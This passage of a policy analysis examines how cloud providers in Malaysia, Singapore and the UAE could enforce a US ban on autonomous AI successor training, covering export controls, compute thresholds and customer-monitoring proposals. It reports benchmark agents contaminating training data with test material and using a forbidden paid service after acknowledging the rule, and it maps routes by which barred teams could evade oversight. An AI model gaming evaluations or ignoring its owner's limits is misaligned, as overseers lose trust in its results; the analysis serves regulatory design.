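At a press conference on 24 November, Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026), a Straits Times report by a journalist with the same surname. But he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around those controls. His government was sharing information with Washington and working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement. *S’pore can facilitate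 US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that he had offered a week earlier to help American officials check how companies use chips in Singapore. Singapore had also asked the United States for information about Megaspeed but did not get all of it.

Deceiving a supplier is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are, so prosecutors there can act without relying on US export controls. In February 2025, they charged three men with fraud, alleging that the men had lied to suppliers about who would receive a set of servers. American companies had supplied the servers, which were then sent from Singapore to Malaysia. A minister said they might contain Nvidia chips. The prosecutors did not charge anyone with breaking US export controls.

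### What a provider has to ask

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore is known to have a general law that requires cloud providers to verify their customers' identities as banks must, or to ask what a customer intends to train. Malaysia has licensed cloud providers under its communications law since 2022, and a 2024 amendment to Singapore's Cybersecurity Act covers major cloud and data-centre companies. These rules mainly cover the providers' own reliability and security, and contain little about who may rent from them.

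Providers check customers to make sure they will be paid and to comply with sanctions, and the US remote-access rule now gives them a strong reason to look for Chinese parent companies. Their terms of service also usually forbid illegal use. A provider might enforce such a term against a customer who broke American law, depending on the wording and on whether the provider is willing to lose the business.

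Neither country restricts autonomous successor training. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, under which organisations should keep people accountable for what their agents do. Malaysia's 2024 guidelines on AI ethics are also voluntary. A Singaporean company could run a training loop that involves no human decisions without breaching either document.

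### Renters A and B in Johor

Malaysian law adds almost no check on renter A, the US team using an American company's machines. The cloud company imports the chips, so the customs records carry its name. A can sign up online from the US without having to deal with a Malaysian official. The Malaysian authorities could learn from the company how much power the site draws, but a single eight-chip server uses about 10 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power capacity in Speedmatrix's lease from DayOne.

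Renter B deals with a local provider, and the local authorities would be no more likely to notice it. If B rented 16 chips from a tenant like Speedmatrix, neither the landlord nor the ministry would ordinarily learn of B. The permit rule does not apply because B moves no chips across a border. B is also not one of the seven companies in the November advice and has no connection to them. A provider that checked B against that list and looked for a Chinese parent would find nothing, and it would have done everything Malaysia had asked of it.

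Washington could try to add B to the names that providers screen for. The Entity List covers foreign parties, so an American team would not appear on it, but a Malaysian company the team set up might. DayOne's reaction suggests that a well-known operator would then drop the customer within days or weeks. But by then the United States would already have identified the team and could arrest its members at home, which would probably stop the project sooner.

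### Asking another government for help

Suppose American prosecutors already suspect B and want the Malaysian provider's records. The formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. The US Justice Department would send the request to Malaysia's Attorney General. The request would have to describe the investigation, the law at issue, the records sought, and how they bear on the offence. If Malaysia agreed, its authorities could obtain a local order requiring the provider to produce the records. The process often takes many months.

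Malaysia and the United States have had a treaty for such requests since 2009. Singapore has no general treaty of this kind with the United States, but its Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act allows it to help a country that promises similar help in return. Both Malaysia and Singapore usually require that the conduct be a crime in their own country as well as in the requesting one, a condition called dual criminality that also applies to extradition. The two offences need not have the same name, so a request about bribery or theft rarely fails on this ground.

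A request about autonomous successor training would probably run into difficulty, because B's team rented computers, paid for them and trained a model, and none of that is in itself an offence in Malaysia or Singapore. A European prosecutor pursuing a university group would have the same problem. Evidence could also be lost during a delay. Businesses must keep their accounts for tax purposes for five years in Singapore and seven in Malaysia, so the invoices should survive, but a provider may delete login records much sooner.

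Either government could still help informally. Its police could pass on what they already knew, or officials could speak privately to the provider. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has said the country will not condone companies that use Singapore to breach foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Taken literally, her statement would cover breaches of an American research ban. But she was speaking about chip controls, and a minister's disapproval does not give the police power to seize a customer's records.

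How much Malaysia and Singapore would help would depend on what Washington was willing to offer or threaten. Both countries have cooperated over chips while insisting that they do not enforce American law, and both need American chips. If the US government cared as much about autonomous training as it does about China, it could use the same leverage, perhaps by making chip licences conditional on help with investigations. Its case would be harder to make, because it would be asking a host country to act against research that the host country's own companies may legally do.

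Singapore's server case suggests a way around the dual-criminality problem. If a provider asked every customer whether an AI system would run the training without human approval, and B lied to get the machines, prosecutors might treat the lie as fraud, which is a crime in all three countries. The question would then be useful even though the provider could not check the answer. At present B can rent without being asked, so it does not have to lie and probably commits no offence that a Malaysian or Singaporean court would recognise.

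## Renting in the United Arab Emirates under agreements with Washington

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the American and Emirati governments agreed which companies could have American chips before the companies bought them. The UAE market therefore has a few dominant operators, all of which need to stay on good terms with Washington. In Malaysia and Singapore, companies bought the chips on an open market, and Washington tried afterwards to find out who was using them.

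### The 2025 agreement

The UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a plan for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) says security guarantees made the deal possible.

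G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the ruling family, was to build the campus, and American companies would run the data centres and sell cloud services from them. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's.

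SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that G42 would keep 20% of the chips for its own business and American companies would get the rest. G42's companies include Khazna, which houses servers for others, and Core42, which rents out GPUs, including some in the United States and Africa. Microsoft is G42's biggest customer and has invested $1.5 billion in the group.

### What is public about the conditions

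Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, calls the security arrangements a "Regulated Technology Environment". According to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, approved Emirati organisations must follow physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. The stated aim is to prevent diversion of the chips and unauthorised access to them. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, on a promotional website, credits G42 with developing the security framework. If that is right, the outside audits matter a good deal, because one of the supervised companies wrote the rules.

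Much less is public about customer screening. The Commerce Department's announcement has only one sentence on it, in which the two governments promise to "enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols" for access to the computing power, and does not list the questions a provider must ask. The department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is only a few paragraphs long and mentions "robust US security standards" without specifying them. No public copy of the full agreement is known, so outsiders cannot tell whether providers have to ask what kind of training a customer plans.

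The governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. Its first interagency meeting was on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. American officials at the meeting tied the UAE's continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

### The campus and its chips

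Most of the campus is still a plan. Al Otaiba's statement gave a 2026 target of 200 megawatts, which could power about 110,000 H100 chips by the rough calculation used for DayOne's lease. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to start work before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected in late October, and there is no known announcement since then that they are running.

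The full 5 gigawatts would equal a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon (2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The final layout is also uncertain. The UAE began to revise the plan after the war with Iran, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iran had named the project as a target, and a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus, according to Stan (2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Inspectors would have more sites to visit, though the number of companies running them need not change.

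In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. A team renting 16 of G42's chips would use less than a two-thousandth of G42's allowance, so a report on the total would reveal little about the team.

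### The July 2026 easing

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a set of close partners that qualify for more licence exemptions. The embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the change as formal recognition that the UAE is one of America's most trusted technology partners. But BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE and exempted only a short list of recipients. It does not enforce that requirement for ordinary buyers in other A:5 countries such as Japan.

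The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) covers UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It excludes Emirati state-owned corporations and government contractors. Other companies can ask to be added, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

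No licence is necessary if the company receiving the chips and "all end users" are on the list. The term "end users" probably doesn't include people who rent the chips. Export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a renter never receives the chip. BIS also wrote separately about "remote end users" in its January rule on sales to China, which suggests that the ordinary term doesn't include them. If it did include everyone who rents a chip, an unlisted research team couldn't rent any that had entered the country under the exemption.

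G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise, and if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. (Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the date as 10 April.) The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. If it means incorporating in the United States, American courts and regulators would gain much more direct authority over the region's biggest GPU rental provider.

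The easing also weakens Washington's control, because BIS cannot attach identity checks to a licence when a company can import chips without one. The July rule does not limit how many chips the listed companies can import. BIS can still threaten to take a company off the list, but that is a less precise tool than a licence condition.

The United States considered more than security when it eased export controls for the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but also the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The agency also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from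 a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report on ChinaTechNews. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about its risks.

### How the November rule applies

The UAE is not among the five countries that BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026. BIS describes the new requirement as additional to the existing ones, which suggests that the UAE's own requirement continues. The position of the fastest chips is less clear. The July rule wrote a licence requirement for slower chips into the regulations for the UAE by name, but for the fastest chips it relied on a worldwide requirement that the November rule rescinds. BIS seems unlikely to have meant to drop the requirement for the fastest chips while keeping it for slower ones.

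The control on remote access applies in the UAE as it does everywhere else. Being on the July list does not exempt Core42, which needs the same licence as any other operator before it serves a large Chinese customer. BIS has threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, and the UAE has more to lose than most because it has only just gained its higher status.

### What a barred team would meet

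If renter A, the American team on an American cloud, chose a data centre in Abu Dhabi instead of Johor, it would sign a contract with a company such as Microsoft or Oracle, which would screen it. The agreement between the governments might add questions about ownership and nationality, but A could answer them honestly and pass. As in Malaysia, the provider would have to obey an American order to hand over records or close the account.

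Renter B wants a locally owned provider. In the UAE that would probably be Core42, because a small Emirati start-up cannot freely import advanced chips. Core42 would screen B under procedures that the two governments have discussed, and would have little reason to turn away an American team with no Chinese owner. If American investigators later asked for B's records, Core42 would have little reason to protect B, since refusing could put its supply of chips at risk for one small customer. Core42 also has machines in the United States, which may give an American court a way to order disclosure. In Malaysia, a similar request could fail because the research is legal there.

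B could still look for a smaller provider with chips too slow for US controls to cover, since the agreement does little about those.

The July list raises a larger problem than either team does, because it now lets the UAE subsidiaries of Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all train advanced models, receive chips without a licence. If a US ban copied the export-control definition of a US person, a laboratory could staff an Abu Dhabi subsidiary with non-Americans and move banned training to its own machines there, where no cloud provider would screen it as a customer. Congress could prevent this by making parent companies responsible for what their subsidiaries train.

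### Adding a condition on training

Washington could probably add a question about autonomous successor training to customer checks more easily in the UAE than anywhere else outside the United States. Officials from both countries already meet in the working group. BIS could make the question a condition of renewing G42's approval in April 2027, and the US government could impose it directly on the American cloud companies if a law allowed it. Washington would have to persuade about a dozen organisations, rather than write a rule for hundreds of landlords and resellers.

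G42 has changed its business under this kind of pressure before. In 2023 and 2024 it began removing Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies as it sought closer ties with American suppliers. Asking customers another question would cost far less than those changes did.

But both governments agreed to the existing conditions because they worry about China and about chips going missing. An auditor who checks that every chip is in its rack and that no Chinese company has access will pass a data centre where an American team is running an illegal training loop. To add a ban on a type of research, Washington would have to persuade the UAE that the research itself was dangerous, or offer something in return.

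The UAE might well resist. It wants to become a centre for AI research and to sell AI services abroad, and a general ban would bind its own laboratories and universities. Its investments in the United States and its military cooperation also give it bargaining power. It might more easily accept a narrower condition, under which providers would refuse training that would be illegal in the customer's home country. This would cover A, B and D without restricting Emirati researchers, although providers would still have to rely largely on what customers said about their work.

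The UAE's promise to align its national security rules with Washington's might help enforce the ban if the United States treated autonomous successor training as a national security matter. But the White House's public description of the promise refers particularly to protecting American technology from diversion, and an Emirati negotiator could fairly reply that renting chips to Americans is not diversion.

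### Where else demand has gone

No ban on autonomous training is in force, so the documented shifts mostly involve Chinese companies looking for American chips. These shifts began before the November rule.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta, Indonesia. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the servers from Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, a large Chinese internet group, was using Blackwell chips in Japan through Datasection, a Japanese company. Japan is not among the five countries with new licence requirements.

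The evidence for Thailand and Brazil is weaker. Megaspeed's plans for Thailand do not show that customers followed the equipment there, and BIS's concern about diversion through Brazil does not show how much demand has moved.

Saudi Arabia is following the UAE's model. Humain's chip allowance carries the same kind of security and reporting conditions as G42's. Emirati companies, meanwhile, are expanding abroad. SemiAnalysis reported that Core42 planned sites in France and Italy and that Khazna was considering a 100-megawatt centre in Turkey. A customer who signs with an Emirati provider may therefore end up using chips in Europe, where the conditions agreed for Abu Dhabi may not apply.

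## Three small training loops measured against the legal thresholds

Several of the rules discussed so far apply only above a set amount of computing power, wherever the rented chips are. The autonomous training loops researchers published in 2026 mostly ran on a single GPU. They fall below the legal thresholds, and simple arithmetic shows how much a loop could grow before reaching one.

### Loops that already exist

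Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch in March 2026. In the project's notes, Karpathy (2026) describes giving an AI agent the code for training a small language model and letting it experiment overnight. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. One GPU runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. Garry Tan explains in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* that the person writes a page of instructions and does not edit the training code.

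Autoresearch has all four steps of a training loop, and nobody has to approve a round. But the models are far weaker than the agent that trains them, so it would be hard to justify calling any of them the agent's successor.

A more demanding test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), appeared the same month. It measured whether AI agents could post-train a language model on their own. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining, normally much the larger, gives the model general knowledge of language and the world. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, for instance by showing it good answers or rewarding it for correct ones. Each agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 to raise the score of a pretrained model of up to 4 billion parameters on one of seven tests, which ranged from competition mathematics to health advice. The agent could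 search the web but received no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The pretrained models scored 7.5% before any post-training, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. Pretrained models often fail by answering in the wrong format, and these scored 18.1% when they first saw a few worked examples, so the agent's gain is less impressive than it looks. Agents beat the developers' versions on some narrow targets. One brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was building a general-purpose assistant, while the agent had only one test to prepare for.

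One of their published logs illustrates this autonomy. Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job that was too long for its time limit and lost nearly six hours. It then cut the data to about a tenth, trained the model again, fixed an error in the model's files and finished with 40 minutes to spare. The model's score on a coding test rose from 0% to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and ten hours on a rented H100 cost at most about $30.

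The agents also broke rules. An automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminating its training data with test material 12 times in 84 runs. Another agent acknowledged an instruction not to generate training data with a paid AI service, but did so several hours later. An unattended agent may do things its owner forbade, which would complicate any prosecution that depends on what the owner knew.

By November, agents were doing much better on the same hardware allowance. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, divides the work among several AI agents. A planning agent picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. The others then work in a loop in which one proposes a single change, another writes the code and starts the training, and a third assesses the change's effect. The system scored 39.02%, compared with 36.23% for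 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary coding tool. Agents had closed about 36% of the gap between the pretrained and official models in March, and about 72% by November.

The language model behind *TrainExplorer* scored 31.70% in an ordinary coding tool, so more than seven points of the improvement came from the division of labour. A threshold on computing power cannot measure that kind of progress.

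*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) comes closer to successor training. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. The project generates practice tasks in post-training and collects records of agents working through them. Developers are meant to use these records to train a model to be better at training models.

### From GPU-hours to operations

The total for a training run is the number of GPUs, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak, is a reasonable figure for useful work. A ten-hour PostTrainBench run then takes at most

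1 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 36,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

It would take almost 700,000 such runs to reach 10²⁵.

The capacity threshold is measured in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824 (989 × 16), so the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule equals about 758 H100s. It equals only 300 chips with a TPP of 40,000, roughly the level of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

Three hypothetical loops cover a useful range. One uses 8 H100s, which fit in a single server, for a week. Another uses 700 for a year. The last uses 2,000, but only for six hours each week. Their totals are:

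- 8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations
- 700 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 21,600 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a week, or 9 × 10²³ in a year

The EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's revoked AI order and California's vetoed SB 1047 used 10²⁶.

| Loop | Share of 10²⁵ operations | Share of 10²⁶ operations | TPP in use | Share of 12 million TPP |
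|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a week | 0.02% | 0.002% | 127,000 | 1% |
| 700 H100s for a year | 88% | 9% | 11.1 million | 92% |
| 2,000 H100s for six hours a week, over a year | 9% | 0.9% | 31.6 million | 264% |

The eight-GPU loop is far below every threshold and would have to run for 99 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Running it for a week costs about $3,400 to $4,000 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100. A week provides enough computing for about 16,000 five-minute experiments like Karpathy's, or 134 ten-hour post-training runs.

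The 700-GPU loop would cost $15 million to $18 million a year, which is small only by the standards of the leading laboratories. It stays under all three figures, but only narrowly under 10²⁵ operations, and that margin depends on the assumed efficiency. If the chips did useful work at 46% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the loop would pass 10²⁵ within the year. It could also pass 10²⁵ by training with 8-bit numbers, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Its TPP would stay the same, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length.

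A loop of that size would have enough computing power to train a strong model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on a close variant of the H100. Seven hundred GPUs would supply that many hours in under six months.

The 2,000-GPU loop far exceeds the capacity threshold, even though its total compute after a year is less than a tenth of 10²⁵ FLOP. About 71 H100s running day and night would do the same work each week with less than a tenth of the permitted TPP. The larger cluster's one advantage is that it produces results in an afternoon instead of a week. If each round depends on the one before, a faster loop can fit in more rounds, so capacity can affect how quickly a loop improves.

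These totals leave out the computing that the agent uses, which usually happens on the AI company's own servers. A full set of 28 PostTrainBench runs cost about $600 to $750 in fees for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with up to $840 for the GPUs. A cumulative threshold would normally exclude the agent's computing, because running a finished model is not training.

### Short bursts under the November rule

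The capacity figure matters for only one of the four test renters, the Chinese company, C. It could run the first two loops without its provider needing a licence, but not the third.

The threshold is access to more than 12 million TPP, and Morrison Foerster's description of it includes no minimum duration or averaging period. TPP measures speed, so a provider that lets C use 2,000 H100s for six hours has given it access to 31.6 million TPP during those hours. The natural reading is that this burst counts in full, as if C had leased the chips for a year.

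An operator might argue otherwise, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "significant volumes of compute", and a volume could mean an amount used over time. By that measure, six hours a week would look modest. The argument seems weak because BIS set the threshold in a unit of speed, but it would be worth raising before comments close in January.

Operators that rent by the hour also have a practical problem, because getting a licence will take much longer than a six-hour burst. If C can start 2,000 GPUs from a web page, the operator needs either a licence in advance or a limit on C's account. It's less clear whether an operator would need a licence if C had the right to call up 2,000 GPUs but never used more than 500.

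A capacity threshold is easier for a provider to apply than a cumulative one. The provider can compare the contract with the threshold on the day it signs, without asking what the customer is building. A cumulative threshold is a better guide to risk, because total training compute has tended to rise with a model's abilities. But someone must add up months of use, possibly across several providers, and decide which of the customer's runs belong to the same model.

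### Why small runs can matter

A team can improve a model without pretraining it. Many developers publish the weights of their pretrained models, so another team can download them and skip the most expensive stage of training. PostTrainBench agents work this way, though with very small models.

DeepSeek further trained a large model, V3, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71% on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from 15.6%. DeepSeek later reported that the training used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, that is at most 1.5 × 10²³ operations, or 1.5% of 10²⁵. The cluster had a TPP of about 8.1 million. The post-training run would therefore have stayed under all three thresholds.

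People designed that run and started from a very good pretrained model. No published agent working alone has matched it. Still, it shows that a run too small to reach any of these thresholds can change what a model can do.

Small runs also produce knowledge, which may matter more than the models. If a loop finds a better way to mix training data, the result is a few lines of code and some settings that anyone can apply to a larger run. The small models trained along the way can then be discarded. A rule based on the size of finished models would not cover the export of that knowledge. Rank and colleagues make the related point that even partial automation could speed up progress in areas with a clear measure of success.

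### Which runs count towards one model

The calculations so far have counted all of a loop's computation, but the legal total could be much smaller. Suppose a loop like Karpathy's runs 100 experiments in a night, each training a fresh model for five minutes and using about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ if only the run that produced the best model counts, but about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ if the 99 failures also count because the agent learned from them.

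Whether the 700-GPU loop trains one model or many could determine whether the law applies. A single model trained for 14 months would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but a thousand separate models trained over the same period would average about 10²² each, far below it.

Existing laws partly define which computation counts toward a threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for the largest AI models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act counts activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Discarded experiments arguably serve the same purpose, but the text does not list them.

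The thresholds are harder to apply to downloaded models, because the original training might count towards every later version. If it does, a student who takes a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and adjusts it for ten hours on one GPU has produced a model above the threshold. That would bring many hobbyists and small companies under rules meant for large developers. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by generally treating someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a 10²⁵-operation model, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the eight-GPU loop 33 years.

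The one-third test suits a company that adapts a model once, but not a loop of successors in which each model starts from the weights of the one before. If every round counts as a separate modification, none may ever use a third of the original computing. If the rounds count together, the total will eventually reach a third, but a regulator would need records of the whole chain. A ban on autonomous successor training that relied on a cumulative threshold would have to specify whether rounds count separately or together.

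### The case for high thresholds

Many people who favour high thresholds would accept this arithmetic but deny that it matters much. They would argue that small loops can discover useful things, but that building a successor to the most capable models still takes an enormous training run. In their view, a law that controls that run controls the step that creates most of the danger.

BIS reasoned similarly in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since rescinded. It said that training the most advanced models required large clusters of chips. Leading developers had increased the computing power and data behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade, and were still increasing them several-fold each year. They planned to build clusters by 2030 that would be many times larger than any that existed.

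A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and their combined TPP would be 42 times the figure in the November rule. Renting them for 69 million GPU-hours would cost roughly $170 million to $210 million. A university group or a five-person start-up couldn't afford that, and any provider renting out that many chips would know it had an unusual customer.

Small-scale success may also be a poor sign of what agents can do with a frontier model. Agents on PostTrainBench train a model for one test at a time, and even with that advantage their models score below the official versions on average. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and has to produce a model good at many things at once. Interview studies of AI researchers, cited by Rank and colleagues, identify computing power as a main constraint on automating their work. If so, a team with eight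 GPUs would soon have more ideas than it could test properly.

High thresholds also exempt many people who pose no danger. If a government lowered a cumulative threshold to 10²¹ operations to cover the eight-GPU loop, it would also cover any project that spent about $2,000 on H100 rental, including ordinary doctoral research. Officials would receive far more reports than they could read, most of them about students.

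The argument is convincing for a team that wants to build a frontier model from scratch. It is weaker for a team that starts from a downloaded model, because someone else has already done the large training run, perhaps legally and years earlier. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero is an example. A fixed threshold also covers less over time, as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations.

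Another difficulty is that the large run may be lawful. Suppose renter B's loop in Malaysia finds a better training method, and B passes it to an American laboratory whose engineers approve every step of a very large run. The provider would then report a run that the ban allows, while the autonomous part happened months earlier on a few rented GPUs. Investigators who received the report would find the connection only if they asked where the method came from.

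The disagreement is partly about what a ban is for. If its purpose is to delay the most capable models, controlling very large runs would achieve much of that, and missing small loops might be acceptable. If lawmakers want people to stay in control of how AI systems improve, they have reason to care about loops of any size. The Sanders–Casar bill serves both aims, since its pause depends on the size of the model but its ban on precursor characteristics applies regardless of size.

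### From small models to large ones

How much a small loop matters depends largely on whether its findings still hold for models thousands of times larger. The evidence is mixed.

Autoresearch's results are encouraging but modest. The website vibecodehq reports that about 48 hours of experiments on a 12-layer model produced some 20 improvements, all of which also worked on 24-layer models. In Karpathy's small-model code, width grows with depth, so the larger models have roughly eight times as many parameters in their main layers. Karpathy found that the changes together cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%. The same saving on a run of 10²⁶ operations would be worth around $20 million, but going from 12 layers to 24 is far too small a step to show that the saving would hold at that scale.

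Human researchers have made much larger jumps in scale. In 2022 a team from Microsoft and OpenAI experimented on a model with 40 million parameters to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of data changes the model. They applied the settings to a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and it beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The search for settings used only 7% as much computing power as pretraining the larger model. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict unseen text. It also found that some specific abilities remained hard to forecast.

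These successes concern settings and average performance, which tend to change smoothly as models grow. New methods scale less reliably. For example, the result of Anthropic's $18,000 supervision project did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that better methods made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the important innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

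If that pattern continues, a small loop will find many modest improvements but may discard the most valuable ideas, because they look unremarkable on a small model. A team could reduce this risk by testing each promising idea at several model sizes and checking whether the benefit grows. These tests take more compute, but the 700-GPU loop could run quite a few of them without crossing any of the three thresholds. PostTrainBench cannot yet show how well agents would do this, since its largest models have only 4 billion parameters.

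## The proposal that compute providers check and monitor their customers

Small training loops stay below most legal thresholds, so the provider renting out the chips may be the only outsider able to notice one. Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that the US government make providers check and monitor their biggest customers, and Heim and colleagues extended the scheme in March 2024. Both versions were designed for the largest training runs, and parts of them work poorly when a customer rents only a few GPUs.

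### How the scheme works

The provider keeps a running total of each customer's operations and compares it with a threshold set at GPT-4's training compute, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold must complete the identity check or lose access. On these figures, the first warning would come at about 10²⁵ operations, far more than the eight-GPU loop could perform.

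Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall just below the threshold, because leading developers use many times more computing power than everyone else. They also thought providers would usually know about the largest orders in advance, since contracts worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team. A small training loop doesn't need a contract that large. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it if developers learned to train equally good models with less computing power.

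Above the threshold, the provider would record which customers it accepted or refused, and report "high-risk" customers to the government. The suggested warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having an unclear source of money, and making large data transfers to or from a country of concern. An American team breaking an American research ban might show none of these signs.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the industry and penalise providers that deliberately ignored them. It could order a provider to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim also suggested spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and an international body to align standards between countries.

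The 2024 version gives providers four jobs: securing their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. To verify a customer's work, the provider would first list which of its hardware could train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. It would ask anyone renting that hardware to declare what they planned to run, compare the declaration with automatic measurements, and investigate if the two disagreed.

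Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to cover American customers too, so renter A would lose the exemption it had under the 2024 federal proposal. Renter A would still escape the checks if its training loop was small.

### What governments have adopted

The federal proposal of January 2024 would have applied the identity check to foreign customers of any size, but the department never finished the rule. Heim and Egan argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment on export controls, that providers could use their ordinary billing systems to monitor and limit each customer's computing use. The November 2026 remote-access rule relies on a similar ability, although it counts the capacity available to Chinese companies instead of every customer's total operations.

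CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that US cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify who their customers were or share that information with the government. No government appears to require providers to monitor what every customer trains.

### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collected technical data about customers' work, mainly to keep machines running well. Providers do not normally read customers' code or data. The table shows what they can learn without reading either.

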